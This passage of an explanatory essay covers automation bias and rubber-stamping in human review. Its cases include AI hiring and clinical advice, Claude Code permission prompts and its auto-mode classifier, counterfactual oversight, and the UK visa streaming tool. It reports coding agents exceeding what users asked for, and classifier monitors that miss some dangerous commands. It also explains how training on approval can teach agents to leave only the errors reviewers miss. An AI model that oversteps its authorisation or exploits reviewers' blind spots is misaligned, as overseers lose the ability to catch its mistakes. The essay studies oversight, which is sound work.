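Recruiters also make choices that each look defensible on their own. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), 528 people chose between job candidates. Some participants received recommendations from an AI that favoured a particular race, and they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, according to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models. Without AI, people chose candidates from each group at equal rates, which suggests that the applications gave no reason to prefer one group.

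The 90% is the highest rate the experimenters observed, so the typical effect was smaller. A recruiter would have trouble noticing a modest shift, because choosing either of two equally qualified candidates is reasonable, and no single file reveals a mistake. The bias appears only when someone counts the choices by group or resubmits the same pair of applications with the names swapped.

*BiasLab* notes that New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using automated hiring tools without a published independent bias audit. Such an audit can detect a preference in the tool even if every recruiter using it believes they are judging each candidate on merit.

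### Whether explanations and caveats help

If reviewers defer because they don't understand how a system fails, explanations can help by making errors quicker to find or easier to recognise. But an explanation can also make a recommendation sound right, which lowers the reviewer's estimate of the chance of error even when the recommendation is wrong.

Suresh, Lao and Liccardi found in *Misplaced Trust* (2020) that giving people more information about a system made them follow its right and wrong advice alike. In a later experiment, clinicians who saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI diagnosed patients accurately 61.7% of the time. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

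Fluent explanations from language models have not solved the problem. Solan (2026), in *Study*, describes a randomised trial in which misleading AI explanations made junior medical students significantly less accurate, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over no explanation.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that answers questions about skin disease and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

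The citations were useful evidence. The AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians rating the sources found support for its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But physicians who saw support also became much less likely to resist a wrong answer:

| | Physician saw a supporting source | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
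| AI wrong, physician right at first: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random. A physician already persuaded by an answer may read its sources more generously, so the table does not prove that the citations caused the change. The counts for wrong advice are also small. Still, one would expect this pattern from a cue that is usually reliable. Relying on such a cue improves accuracy on average but causes harm when the cue is wrong, and human review is supposed to catch those cases.

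General expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

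Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinical training also sharply reduced the influence of fluent AI explanations but did not eliminate it. The experiment included nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians. Experience seems to help most when people can judge the case directly, as a radiologist can with a mammogram. IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence on Anthropic's analysts, who were choosing between defensible methods.

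Experts do not always defer to AI. Mahdavi et al. (2026) found that cardiologists often rejected an AI's recommendations and used them as a prompt to look more closely. The cardiologists said they disagreed mainly because the AI could not take account of a patient's history and other illnesses. Like the child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overruled wrong scores, they had a concrete reason to doubt the algorithm. However, some of the advice they rejected may have been right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found examples of clinicians relying on AI too little as well as too much.

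A caveat that names the weak cases should work better than a general warning, although these experiments did not test such a caveat. The warning "This system can make mistakes" applies to all 10,000 grant applications and gives the caseworker no reason to open one file before another. The "Verify" display that failed in Skitka's flight simulator was similarly general. The caveat "The scores are unreliable for flats" would direct the caseworker to 350 files. The office can also send every application for a flat to the high-scrutiny group, whatever its score, so that it does not depend on each caseworker remembering the caveat.

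This works only for weaknesses that the developers know about. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had precise figures, including separate error rates for normal and abnormal hearts, but those figures described the AI before it broke.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another common proposal is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the recommendation. Reviewers who see the AI's answer first can anchor on it, meaning they start from that answer and adjust too little. Someone who has already studied the case should be harder to sway.

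Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned participants to answer either before or after seeing the AI's recommendation. Answering first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, 52% of the final answers were correct among participants who answered first, compared with 65% among those who saw the recommendation first. Some who answered first had reached the right answer alone and then abandoned it. With 24 people in each group, this difference may not hold elsewhere, but the experiment does not support the idea that answering first protects people from a failing AI.

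*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) describes an experiment in which 32 throat specialists judged patients' conditions, then reviewed their answers after seeing an AI's assessment and its written reasons. Their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%, but they were not clearly more likely to adopt the AI's advice when it was right than when it was wrong. Participants in both this experiment and the one by Chanda and colleagues answered before seeing the AI's answer, so neither experiment can show whether they would have done worse if they had seen it first.

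A small comparison in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also goes against the proposal. Five specialists formed hypotheses first and then used an AI in a process that built on them, while six other doctors worked alongside the AI throughout. The second group agreed with the AI less and was no less accurate. This is weak evidence because the comparison involved only 11 doctors, who differed in seniority.

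The Anthropic trial suggests that forming an opinion first helps analysts resist the agent's influence, but not by much. Analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. The agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions, according to KIberblick. In 39%, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents should present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first. Presenting both cases may matter more, since an analyst who states a view and then hears only arguments against it will often abandon it.

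Answering first also leaves a record of what reviewers thought without the AI, which is useful even if they then defer to it. Schlicker and colleagues needed such a record to tell that participants' unaided skill had not declined, and they had it only for the half who answered first. A hospital could use the same record to monitor its AI. Twenty doctors like the one in the earlier calculation, reading ten recordings each, would disagree with an AI that is 90% accurate about 52 times in 200, and about 88 times if its accuracy fell to 60%. One doctor would see disagreements rise from two or three in ten to four or five, which could easily be chance, but the hospital would have good reason to investigate. It would still need to examine some of the disputed cases in full, because the count alone cannot show whether the AI or the doctors have become less accurate.

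## Approving a coding agent's commands in Claude Code

Each physician in the heart-sound experiment made 40 decisions. A developer using a coding agent may have to make hundreds a day, nearly all about harmless commands. This repetition is another cause of rubber-stamping. Claude Code, the agent in Anthropic's coin-flip trial, writes and runs software on the user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In August 2026, Anthropic published evidence that many users approve these requests out of habit and began handing the decision to an automated check.

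### What a permission prompt asks

An example prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows a short description ("Run the test suite") and the command ("npm test"), followed by a question about whether to proceed. The user can agree, agree and stop future prompts for that kind of command, agree and switch to automated checks, or refuse.

According to *Shall We Approve?* (2026), answering an approval prompt well requires the user to work out what the command will do and whether that falls within what they asked for. The text of a command often reveals neither. For example, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Of the 290 problem reports analysed in that paper, 31 involved prompts that did not show what a command would do. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking because they would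 otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. Most approval prompts in commercial agents show one line of raw command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), while more informative previews of changes usually accompany file edits.

Many approval prompts are not worth reading closely. Suppose one command in 5,000 is dangerous, and a careful reading takes 15 seconds, costs €0.25 and catches 80% of dangerous commands. If a command could do at most €500 of damage, reading it prevents about €0.08 of damage on average, which is less than the reading costs. If it could destroy a database worth €50,000, reading it prevents about €8 of damage on average. A sensible user would approve the first command without reading it closely and study the second, but the two prompts look alike, so the user has to glance at every prompt to tell which kind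 it is, and it is easy to stop doing that after a few hundred harmless commands.

### How users answer

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping on its own, because nearly all commands are harmless. The comparison with plans is more suggestive, since both requests come from the same software and users do sometimes reject plans. But people can reject a plan just because they prefer a different design, so closer reading may not explain the whole difference.

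Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission prompts or turned them off for a type of shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

Carelessness does not seem to fully explain why developers rubber-stamp coding agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code does not make up for rubber-stamping actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program.

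Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear more about such problems and approve more prompts, and the gap remained. The developers were volunteers describing their own behavior, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

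### The planted command

To measure whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. That command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

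The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved, and they rejected six that it allowed. These figures are enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
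| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. At their overall catch rate of 13.6%, the testers would have rejected about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Those commands were apparently harder for people to catch too, so a second check by a tired user adds even less than the overall rate suggests.

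Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change. The testers' decline is the study's most direct evidence that repeated prompts make people less vigilant, but it compares different testers, because each saw only one planted command. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized when that command appeared. If the timing was not random, testers who click quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing it.

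Repetition within the session also doesn't explain most of the failures, since testers missed about 83% of even the early commands. They may already have had a habit of clicking "yes" from their own work. They also had little reason to protect a test environment that contained none of their files, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete a month's work. But people may pay more attention than usual when they know someone is evaluating them.

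Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study cannot show whether a few vigilant testers would catch nearly all such commands or whether every tester would catch a small share. Anthropic sells the product and had a commercial reason to remove the interruptions. It reports that teams using the classifier submit about 25% more code changes.

People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped. The prompts described each action in plain language, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge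 pass, and more than a third of the actions were worth refusing. By contrast, Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command among many harmless ones, and many had already seen dozens of prompts. The 13.6% figure is therefore not a general measure of how well people supervise agents.

Yan's experiment also gives reason to doubt that fewer prompts would be enough. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had marked for review, including all seven that went too far, and blocked 53.9% of them. A third group set its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask me" and saw an average of 10.9 prompts. Their rate of blocking overreach was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who answered all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about a developer's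 full working day. But it shows that people can approve unwanted actions even when they have asked to decide for themselves.

### Letting the classifier decide

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would start in "auto mode", in which the classifier, not the user, reviews actions. The change took effect on 14 August for users who had not chosen another default. An October update extended the change to most Claude apps, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the starting mode for terminal sessions in recent versions of Claude Code on any plan.

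The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

A reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous command, so a high catch rate means little without the false alarm rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. That is only about nine misses, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

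If agents issued 100,000 commands, 20 of them dangerous, about 17 of the dangerous ones would run at the testers' catch rate. At the classifier's two measured rates, two or three would run, and about 400 harmless commands would be wrongly blocked. After a wrong block, the agent usually just has to try again, so the trade-off looks good for most users.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is less reliable. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes and may have used them for different kinds of work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how common harm was in each mode overall.

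Anthropic states that auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review changes to important production systems themselves. In March it called the classifier "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on such systems. In most of the misses it examined then, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. Users know what they meant better than a classifier can infer it, so there is a reason to keep asking them about the few actions where a misunderstanding would do serious damage.

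Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier let through and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He would rather run agents where they cannot reach anything valuable, which reduces the damage from a bad command whether a person or the classifier misses it.

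### Redesigning the work for the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same problem. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who mostly watch a machine lose the attention and skill they need to correct it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues would therefore redesign agents and workplaces around the needs of the people who supervise the agents.

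Some of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals would reduce the number of decisions a reviewer makes. An agent could work without permission within clear limits, then present all its changes together for review when it finishes a unit of work. Other proposals would give reviewers breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. The reviewer would also be someone who doesn't benefit from a quick approval, whereas a developer using Claude Code both reviews and benefits. Employers could plant errors to detect when a reviewer's attention is failing, though Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is also workplace surveillance.

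Some evidence supports having people review larger units than single commands. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, and developers in Wu's survey who inspected the changes to their code were less likely to approve several sensitive kinds of action without reading them. Neither finding shows that a redesign would lead people to catch more dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not test their combined proposals on coding agents. To match Anthropic's classifier, the testers would have to catch more than six times as much as they did.

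The two approaches also overlap, since Mitchell and colleagues want automatic checks for things that need no human judgement, and auto mode can be seen as a much broader version of this. They differ on what the person should do afterwards. Under auto mode, a user may go for weeks without examining a command and then face a manual prompt because the classifier has blocked three actions in a row. The case is likely to be unusual, and the user will be out of practice. Bainbridge's irony applies here, even if the classifier is safer on average.

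Rubber-stamping can also distort training, because AI developers often use people's approval as a sign that a system did well. If tired users approve almost anything with a confident summary, training on their approvals can reward confident summaries, which makes the next round of review harder. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, similarly warns against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue. A model trained only on the testers' answers would predict approval for nearly every dangerous command.

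### Predicting a careful judgement

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had proposed a way to get better judgements from people without asking them about every case. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for his project on "counterfactual human oversight". In *Human in counterfactual loop*, on the website Arbital, Christiano describes the procedure:

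1. Whenever the system needs a human decision, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads very rarely, say 0.001% of the time.
2. If the coin lands heads, a person receives the case and its context. They can take as long as they need, and may answer long after the system has acted.
3. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what the person would decide if consulted and acts on that prediction.

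Over 10 million decisions, the coin would come up heads about 100 times. A reviewer with 100 hours could give each of those cases an hour. Reviewing all 10 million in the same time would leave 0.036 seconds per case, far less than even the Cigna doctors reportedly took.

Auto mode resembles the third step, since a model judges whether the user would have authorised an action. But the model in Christiano's scheme predicts what someone would answer after thinking the case through, which may differ greatly from what a developer would click on the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon. He suggests testing whether an AI or a person deciding on the spot better predicts the result of long deliberation. If the AI does, he argues, the objection to letting it decide becomes much weaker.

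Random selection also deals with the selective-labels problem. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano argues that if the system cannot predict which decisions a person will examine, the examined cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest. A system that behaves well on the examined cases should therefore behave well on the others.

A small sample can still miss rare failures. If one decision in 10,000 is disastrously wrong, 10 million decisions will include about 1,000 disasters, but 100 random checks have only about a 1% chance of including any of them. The system would then have to predict people's objections from other things it knows about them. Christiano thinks a capable system could often do this. For example, someone who has asked movers to be careful with some boxes would obviously object to a plan to drop them, even if nobody has asked about that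 plan.

The harder problem is that the person may examine a bad case at length and approve it anyway. Christiano writes that with a strong predictor, any failure comes either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake that would also have happened under human oversight. His proposal addresses the first kind. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the second kind will be common when AI agents do AI safety research.

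They argue that training on human approval teaches agents to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice but not the ones they miss, so the mistakes that remain are mostly those reviewers are least likely to catch. In an invented example, a batch of research contains 800 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 200 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Each round of training removes the errors that reviewers caught in the previous batch and adds no new ones.

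| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | All errors | Reviewers' catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 74% |
| After one round | 80 | 180 | 260 | 35% |
| After two rounds | 8 | 162 | 170 | 14% |

The reviewers are as careful and skilled as they were at the start, and the research has improved, but they find only about 23 errors in the last batch. If they assume that they still catch 74%, they will conclude that about eight remain, when there are nearly 150. Selecting cases at random does not correct this, because the same people review them and overlook the same mistakes. More time helps only if it lets them recognise subtle errors.

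How far this applies depends on the task. An attentive engineer can usually recognise that a command to delete a database is dangerous, so the main difficulty in Claude Code is getting someone to read the command carefully. Bowkis and colleagues discuss tasks that have no clear test of success and on which even expert judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a new AI system is safe. They note that many errors in AI-written research are still relatively easy to catch. They predict, based on how training works, that the rest will become harder to find, but they do not measure this.

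In many sciences, later experiments expose mistakes that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research cannot count on this, because an overconfident assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. The two main remedies they consider are splitting a difficult judgement into smaller ones that people can make reliably, and training agents on tasks that are easier to check in the hope that the good performance carries over. Neither is ready, partly because the smaller judgements may share a hidden mistake. To measure progress, they suggest asking non-experts to review work that only experts can judge reliably. The experts' answers would show which errors the non-experts missed.

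## Visa applications sorted into red, amber and green by the UK Home Office

Software can influence people's decisions without recommending anything, just by sorting their cases. From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications green, amber or red according to risk. Caseworkers still decided every application, and officially the colour determined only how closely they should examine it.

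### What each colour meant

Bolt (2017), then Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, examined the tool in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*. At that time, the tool assigned a colour by working through yes/no questions about the applicant. A later version added up points. Bolt (2020), in *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, lists factors including nationality, age, occupation, reason for travel, travel history and a year's records of immigration abuse by similar groups of applicants.

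Caseworkers' daily targets depended on the application's colour. The table shows the targets for visitor visas at the Croydon office in south London, and what its staff decided in January and February 2017.

| | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily target per caseworker | 75 | 35 | 25 |
| Time per application in a 7.5-hour day | 6 minutes | 13 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Applications | 13,560 | 3,662 | 6,421 |
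| Share refused | 3.6% | 18.9% | 51.4% |
| Decision needing a manager's sign-off because of the colour | Refusal | Neither | Approval |

Amber and red applications also called for extra checks, such as verifying documents or telephoning an employer. Istanbul had a fourth colour, "super green", with a target of 100 a day. Junior staff could decide these applications because little or no judgement was needed. Caseworkers sometimes exceeded the targets. In November 2016, those in Istanbul averaged 137 decisions a day, or just over three minutes per decision, though managers said that borrowed staff and longer days may explain part of this.

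Small changes to the tool could alter how much attention an application received. When someone temporarily deleted one question, the tool rated some applications amber that would normally have been green, and staff had to spend longer on them.

### Green files and red files

Bolt warned in 2017 that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool" through confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits existing beliefs and discount the rest. He was particularly concerned about green applications, but the bias can affect green and red ones differently.

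A caseworker with six minutes for a green application may approve it without noticing a forged bank statement. This is ordinary rubber-stamping, and it leaves little evidence. Guidance told staff who approved a green application to keep a note of their reasons but no copies of the supporting documents. In 13 of the 40 Croydon approvals that inspectors sampled before visiting, the note was a stock paragraph with no details of the applicant. Auditors checking a random sample months later would have had little to examine apart from the application form.

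A red application gets three times as long, so the caseworker is more likely to read it properly, but they may read it looking for reasons to refuse. They may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a caseworker weighs everything in a file and puts the chance that the applicant will overstay at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. They then see that the application is red, and know that overstayers are four times as likely as other applicants to be rated red. Treating the colour as new evidence raises the odds to 4 to 4, or 50%. But if the tool rated the application red because of the same job and travel history that the caseworker has already weighed, the chance is still 20%. The tool also used abuse records that were not in the file, so a red rating could contain some new information, but the caseworker can't tell how much from the colour alone.

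Prejudice may make this worse. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) describes three Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which 2,854 participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts. Participants were no more likely to follow a score from an algorithm than one from a human expert. But in the second experiment, they were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name. A caseworker might similarly accept a red rating more readily when it matches a stereotype about the applicant's country.

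Inspectors found refusals that ignored favourable evidence. A delivery driver living in Israel applied to join a five-day trip his employer was giving staff and their families. Officials contacted the employer, who confirmed everything, but they still refused the visa, partly because only the employer's letter supported the driver's account of his income. The Home Office reversed the decision after inspectors questioned it, but the group had already travelled. Inspectors disputed 16 of the 99 visitor refusals they sampled at the two offices. The Home Office reversed six of these and agreed to reassess seven. Bolt does not give the colours of these applications, so the errors may have had nothing to do with the tool.

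The refusal rates also cannot show whether caseworkers simply followed the colours. Caseworkers would refuse red applications far more often than green ones if they obeyed the colours, but also if they reviewed each file carefully and the tool identified risky applications well. The Home Office could have distinguished between these explanations with a blind review, in which a second group of caseworkers assessed the same files without seeing the colours.

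Staff did not refuse every red application. Croydon approved nearly half of its red visitor applications in early 2017. It approved 72% of red applications to settle in the UK, but only 62.5% of amber ones. During his second inspection, Bolt watched an officer approve two linked red applications after checking the evidence, though the officer may have been unusually careful with the chief inspector watching. Croydon staff told Bolt that they approved 55% of red visitor applications from Africa and 99.5% of green ones. He was confident that red did not mean automatic refusal, but less sure that staff were assessing every green application on its merits.

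### Why agreeing was cheaper

A caseworker who wanted to approve a red application or refuse a green one needed a manager's sign-off. A decision that matched the colour did not need this sign-off, although managers reviewed some decisions for other reasons, such as suspected deception.

The rule has an obvious purpose, since an unexpected decision is more likely to be a mistake. Bolt found that the required reviews were generally an effective safeguard. But the rule also makes disagreement more expensive. Caseworkers decide on the balance of probabilities, so they should approve a visa if the applicant is more likely than not to qualify. Suppose a caseworker regards a wrong decision of either kind as equivalent to 60 minutes of extra work, and getting a sign-off takes 12 minutes. If p is the chance that the applicant qualifies, approving a red application has an expected cost of

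60 × (1 − p) + 12

and refusing it costs 60 × p. Approval is the cheaper choice only when p is above 60%. For a green application, the sign-off adds 12 minutes to the cost of refusing instead, and the threshold falls to 40%.

| Chance that the applicant qualifies | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| 55% | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| 65% | Approve | Approve | Approve |

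The caseworker in this example reads the file correctly and has no confirmation bias. They face a penalty for disagreeing even when they are right, whereas in McLaughlin and Spiess's model of doctors the penalty applied only to those who turned out to be wrong. The example leaves out the work of writing a refusal notice, which adds effort to refusing an application of any colour.

Croydon's five managers had more than 3,600 decisions that went against the colour rating to check in January and February 2017, or about 18 each per working day. They told inspectors that they had not been able to do "dip sampling", the random checks meant to cover other decisions. About 13,000 green approvals, more than half of all visitor decisions in those two months, therefore had almost no chance of being checked again. Staffing was still a problem in summer 2018, when eight managers could give only light-touch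 reviews to the work of 45 decision makers.

The Home Office also treated staff agreement with the tool as a sign that it was working. Its review rules stated that "Green cases should normally fall to be issued" and that refusals should be minimal if staff were refining and using the tool properly. But few refusals of green cases is poor evidence that the tool is accurate when the green rating itself makes refusing harder. A better test compares the ratings with outcomes that the reviewer does not determine. In medical screening, for example, these include cancers that later appear in patients whose scans looked normal.

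### The legal challenge

In June 2020, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and law, asked the High Court to declare the tool unlawful (Trendall, 2020, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*).

British equality law generally prohibits discrimination by nationality, but a minister can authorise closer scrutiny of applicants from particular countries. The case therefore depended partly on whether the colours affected decisions as well as scrutiny. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020) reports the claimants' argument that a red rating encouraged caseworkers to give negative evidence more weight. The claimants cited the gap in success rates and Bolt's warning from 2017. The warning supports them better than the gap does, for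 the reason given above, but Bolt warned of a risk and did not find that the tool was already making the decisions.

They also argued that the tool was irrational because it reinforced its own ratings. The Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, whose applicants automatically received a red rating. A nationality could be listed for having many "adverse events", which included visa refusals as well as overstaying. Suppose 1,000 people apply from one country, and caseworkers who saw no colours would refuse 10% of them. If a red rating raises that to 15%, it creates 50 extra adverse events, which help to keep the country on the list. The Home Office cannot discover whether these 50 people would have obeyed the rules, because it never let them travel. This is another case of the selective-labels problem, and it is worse here because refusals also count as evidence of risk.

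The Home Office told IT Pro that it used the tool "only" to allocate applications, "not to decide them" (*Streaming AI for visa applications is biased, rights group claims*). On 3 August 2020, government lawyers wrote that the department would stop using the tool while redesigning the process, but denied that it was discriminatory. The department stopped using it on 7 August, before any hearing. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* calls this the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm. The case ended the tool's use, but no judge ruled on whether the tool was lawful.

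What counts as a human decision therefore remained unsettled. Kazim and Tomlinson suggest several existing legal principles that could apply to automation bias, though they wrote in 2023 that courts had not yet applied them to it. An official who follows a system's output without thinking it through may have unlawfully given up their discretion, and one who relies on it too heavily may have failed to make adequate inquiries.

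### When only some people get a human decision

Reuben Binns and Michael Veale analyse this kind of process in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021). Data protection law in Britain and the EU restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means, but many systems combine automated and human stages. Binns and Veale point out that such a system can involve adequate human input overall while deciding some people's cases automatically. For example, a lender's software might approve 800 of 1,000 applications instantly and send the other 200 to an experienced loan officer. The officer may examine those 200 carefully, but the other 800 are still decided without human review.

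An early automated stage can also limit what a person can decide later. If software cuts 1,000 job applications to 50 for a recruiter to interview, the recruiter makes the final choice, but the software has already rejected 950 people. Binns and Veale ask where the legally relevant decision lies in such cases, and whether a person's right to human involvement should depend on which route their case happened to take. They doubt that courts and regulators will find one clear and consistent answer.

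Every visa application went to a caseworker, so the Home Office's process was not formally automated. In Croydon, staff went against the colour rating in 49% of red visitor applications but under 4% of green ones. The combined rate of about 18% can therefore give a misleading picture of how much judgement they exercised.

### What replaced the tool

Neal (2023) describes what replaced the red, amber and green system in *An inspection of visit visa operations*. At first, staff checked by hand whether applicants met at least three of four conditions: recent travel to or residence in certain countries, a trip costing no more than a tenth of their annual income, two years in work (for the applicant or a sponsor), and a stay of less than a month. Applicants who did were classed as "non-complex" and went to junior officers, while the rest were classed as "complex" and went to more senior ones.

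The Home Office resumed using nationality to sort applications in October 2021, with a new ministerial authorisation for closer scrutiny. In November it introduced a partly automated version of the sorting system, now called the Complexity Application Routing Solution. When Neal inspected the system, it had 41 risk profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that sent applications to the complex group. It routed people by nationality alone only if they held one of four nationalities it treated as low risk.

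The new names describe how difficult an application is to decide, whereas "red" suggested what the decision should be. One manager told inspectors that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue", and that routing now influenced decisions less. Inspectors sampled 100 applications and found no sign of such influence in 81. In the other 19, the caseworker had written that they took the routing into account, which staff described as standard wording. As with the colours, inspectors cannot rule out from the files an influence that the caseworker did not record or notice.

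The clearer change was to the review rules, which now require managers or colleagues to review 10% of both complex and non-complex decisions. Caseworkers can therefore no longer avoid review by agreeing with the category. But inspectors found that the number of reviews done in practice depended on who was available. Home Office (2023) replied that it had already implemented four of Neal's five recommendations, including one to improve these checks.

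A junior officer who doubts a non-complex application can approve it or pass it to a senior colleague, but applications passed on do not count towards the junior officer's target of 40 to 50 a day, so officers still have a reason not to disagree with the classification. Even so, they were evidently not approving everything. Of about 3,600 applications received on 1 November 2022 that were apparently non-complex initially, officers passed on 529, or roughly 15%. Only 30% of the applications passed on received a decision within 15 working days, compared with 92% of those that stayed non-complex, so the route may affect how long applicants wait even if it doesn't change the decision.

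The system has since spread. The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution* (2025) covers student visas, and a separate version has sorted family reunion applications since April 2025. In *Visas*, a parliamentary answer for the government, Malhotra (2024) said that neither the streaming tool nor its replacement used AI. The Home Office does use generative AI to summarise asylum cases. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) reports that experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July.

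### How many cases to flag

A department that worries about missing risky applications might respond by rating more of them red. This also changes what red means to the people who see it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge who receives an algorithm's recommendations. They define responsiveness as the probability that the judge follows a recommendation that differs from what they would have decided alone. In one version of the model, judges have a limited capacity to act on warnings, and

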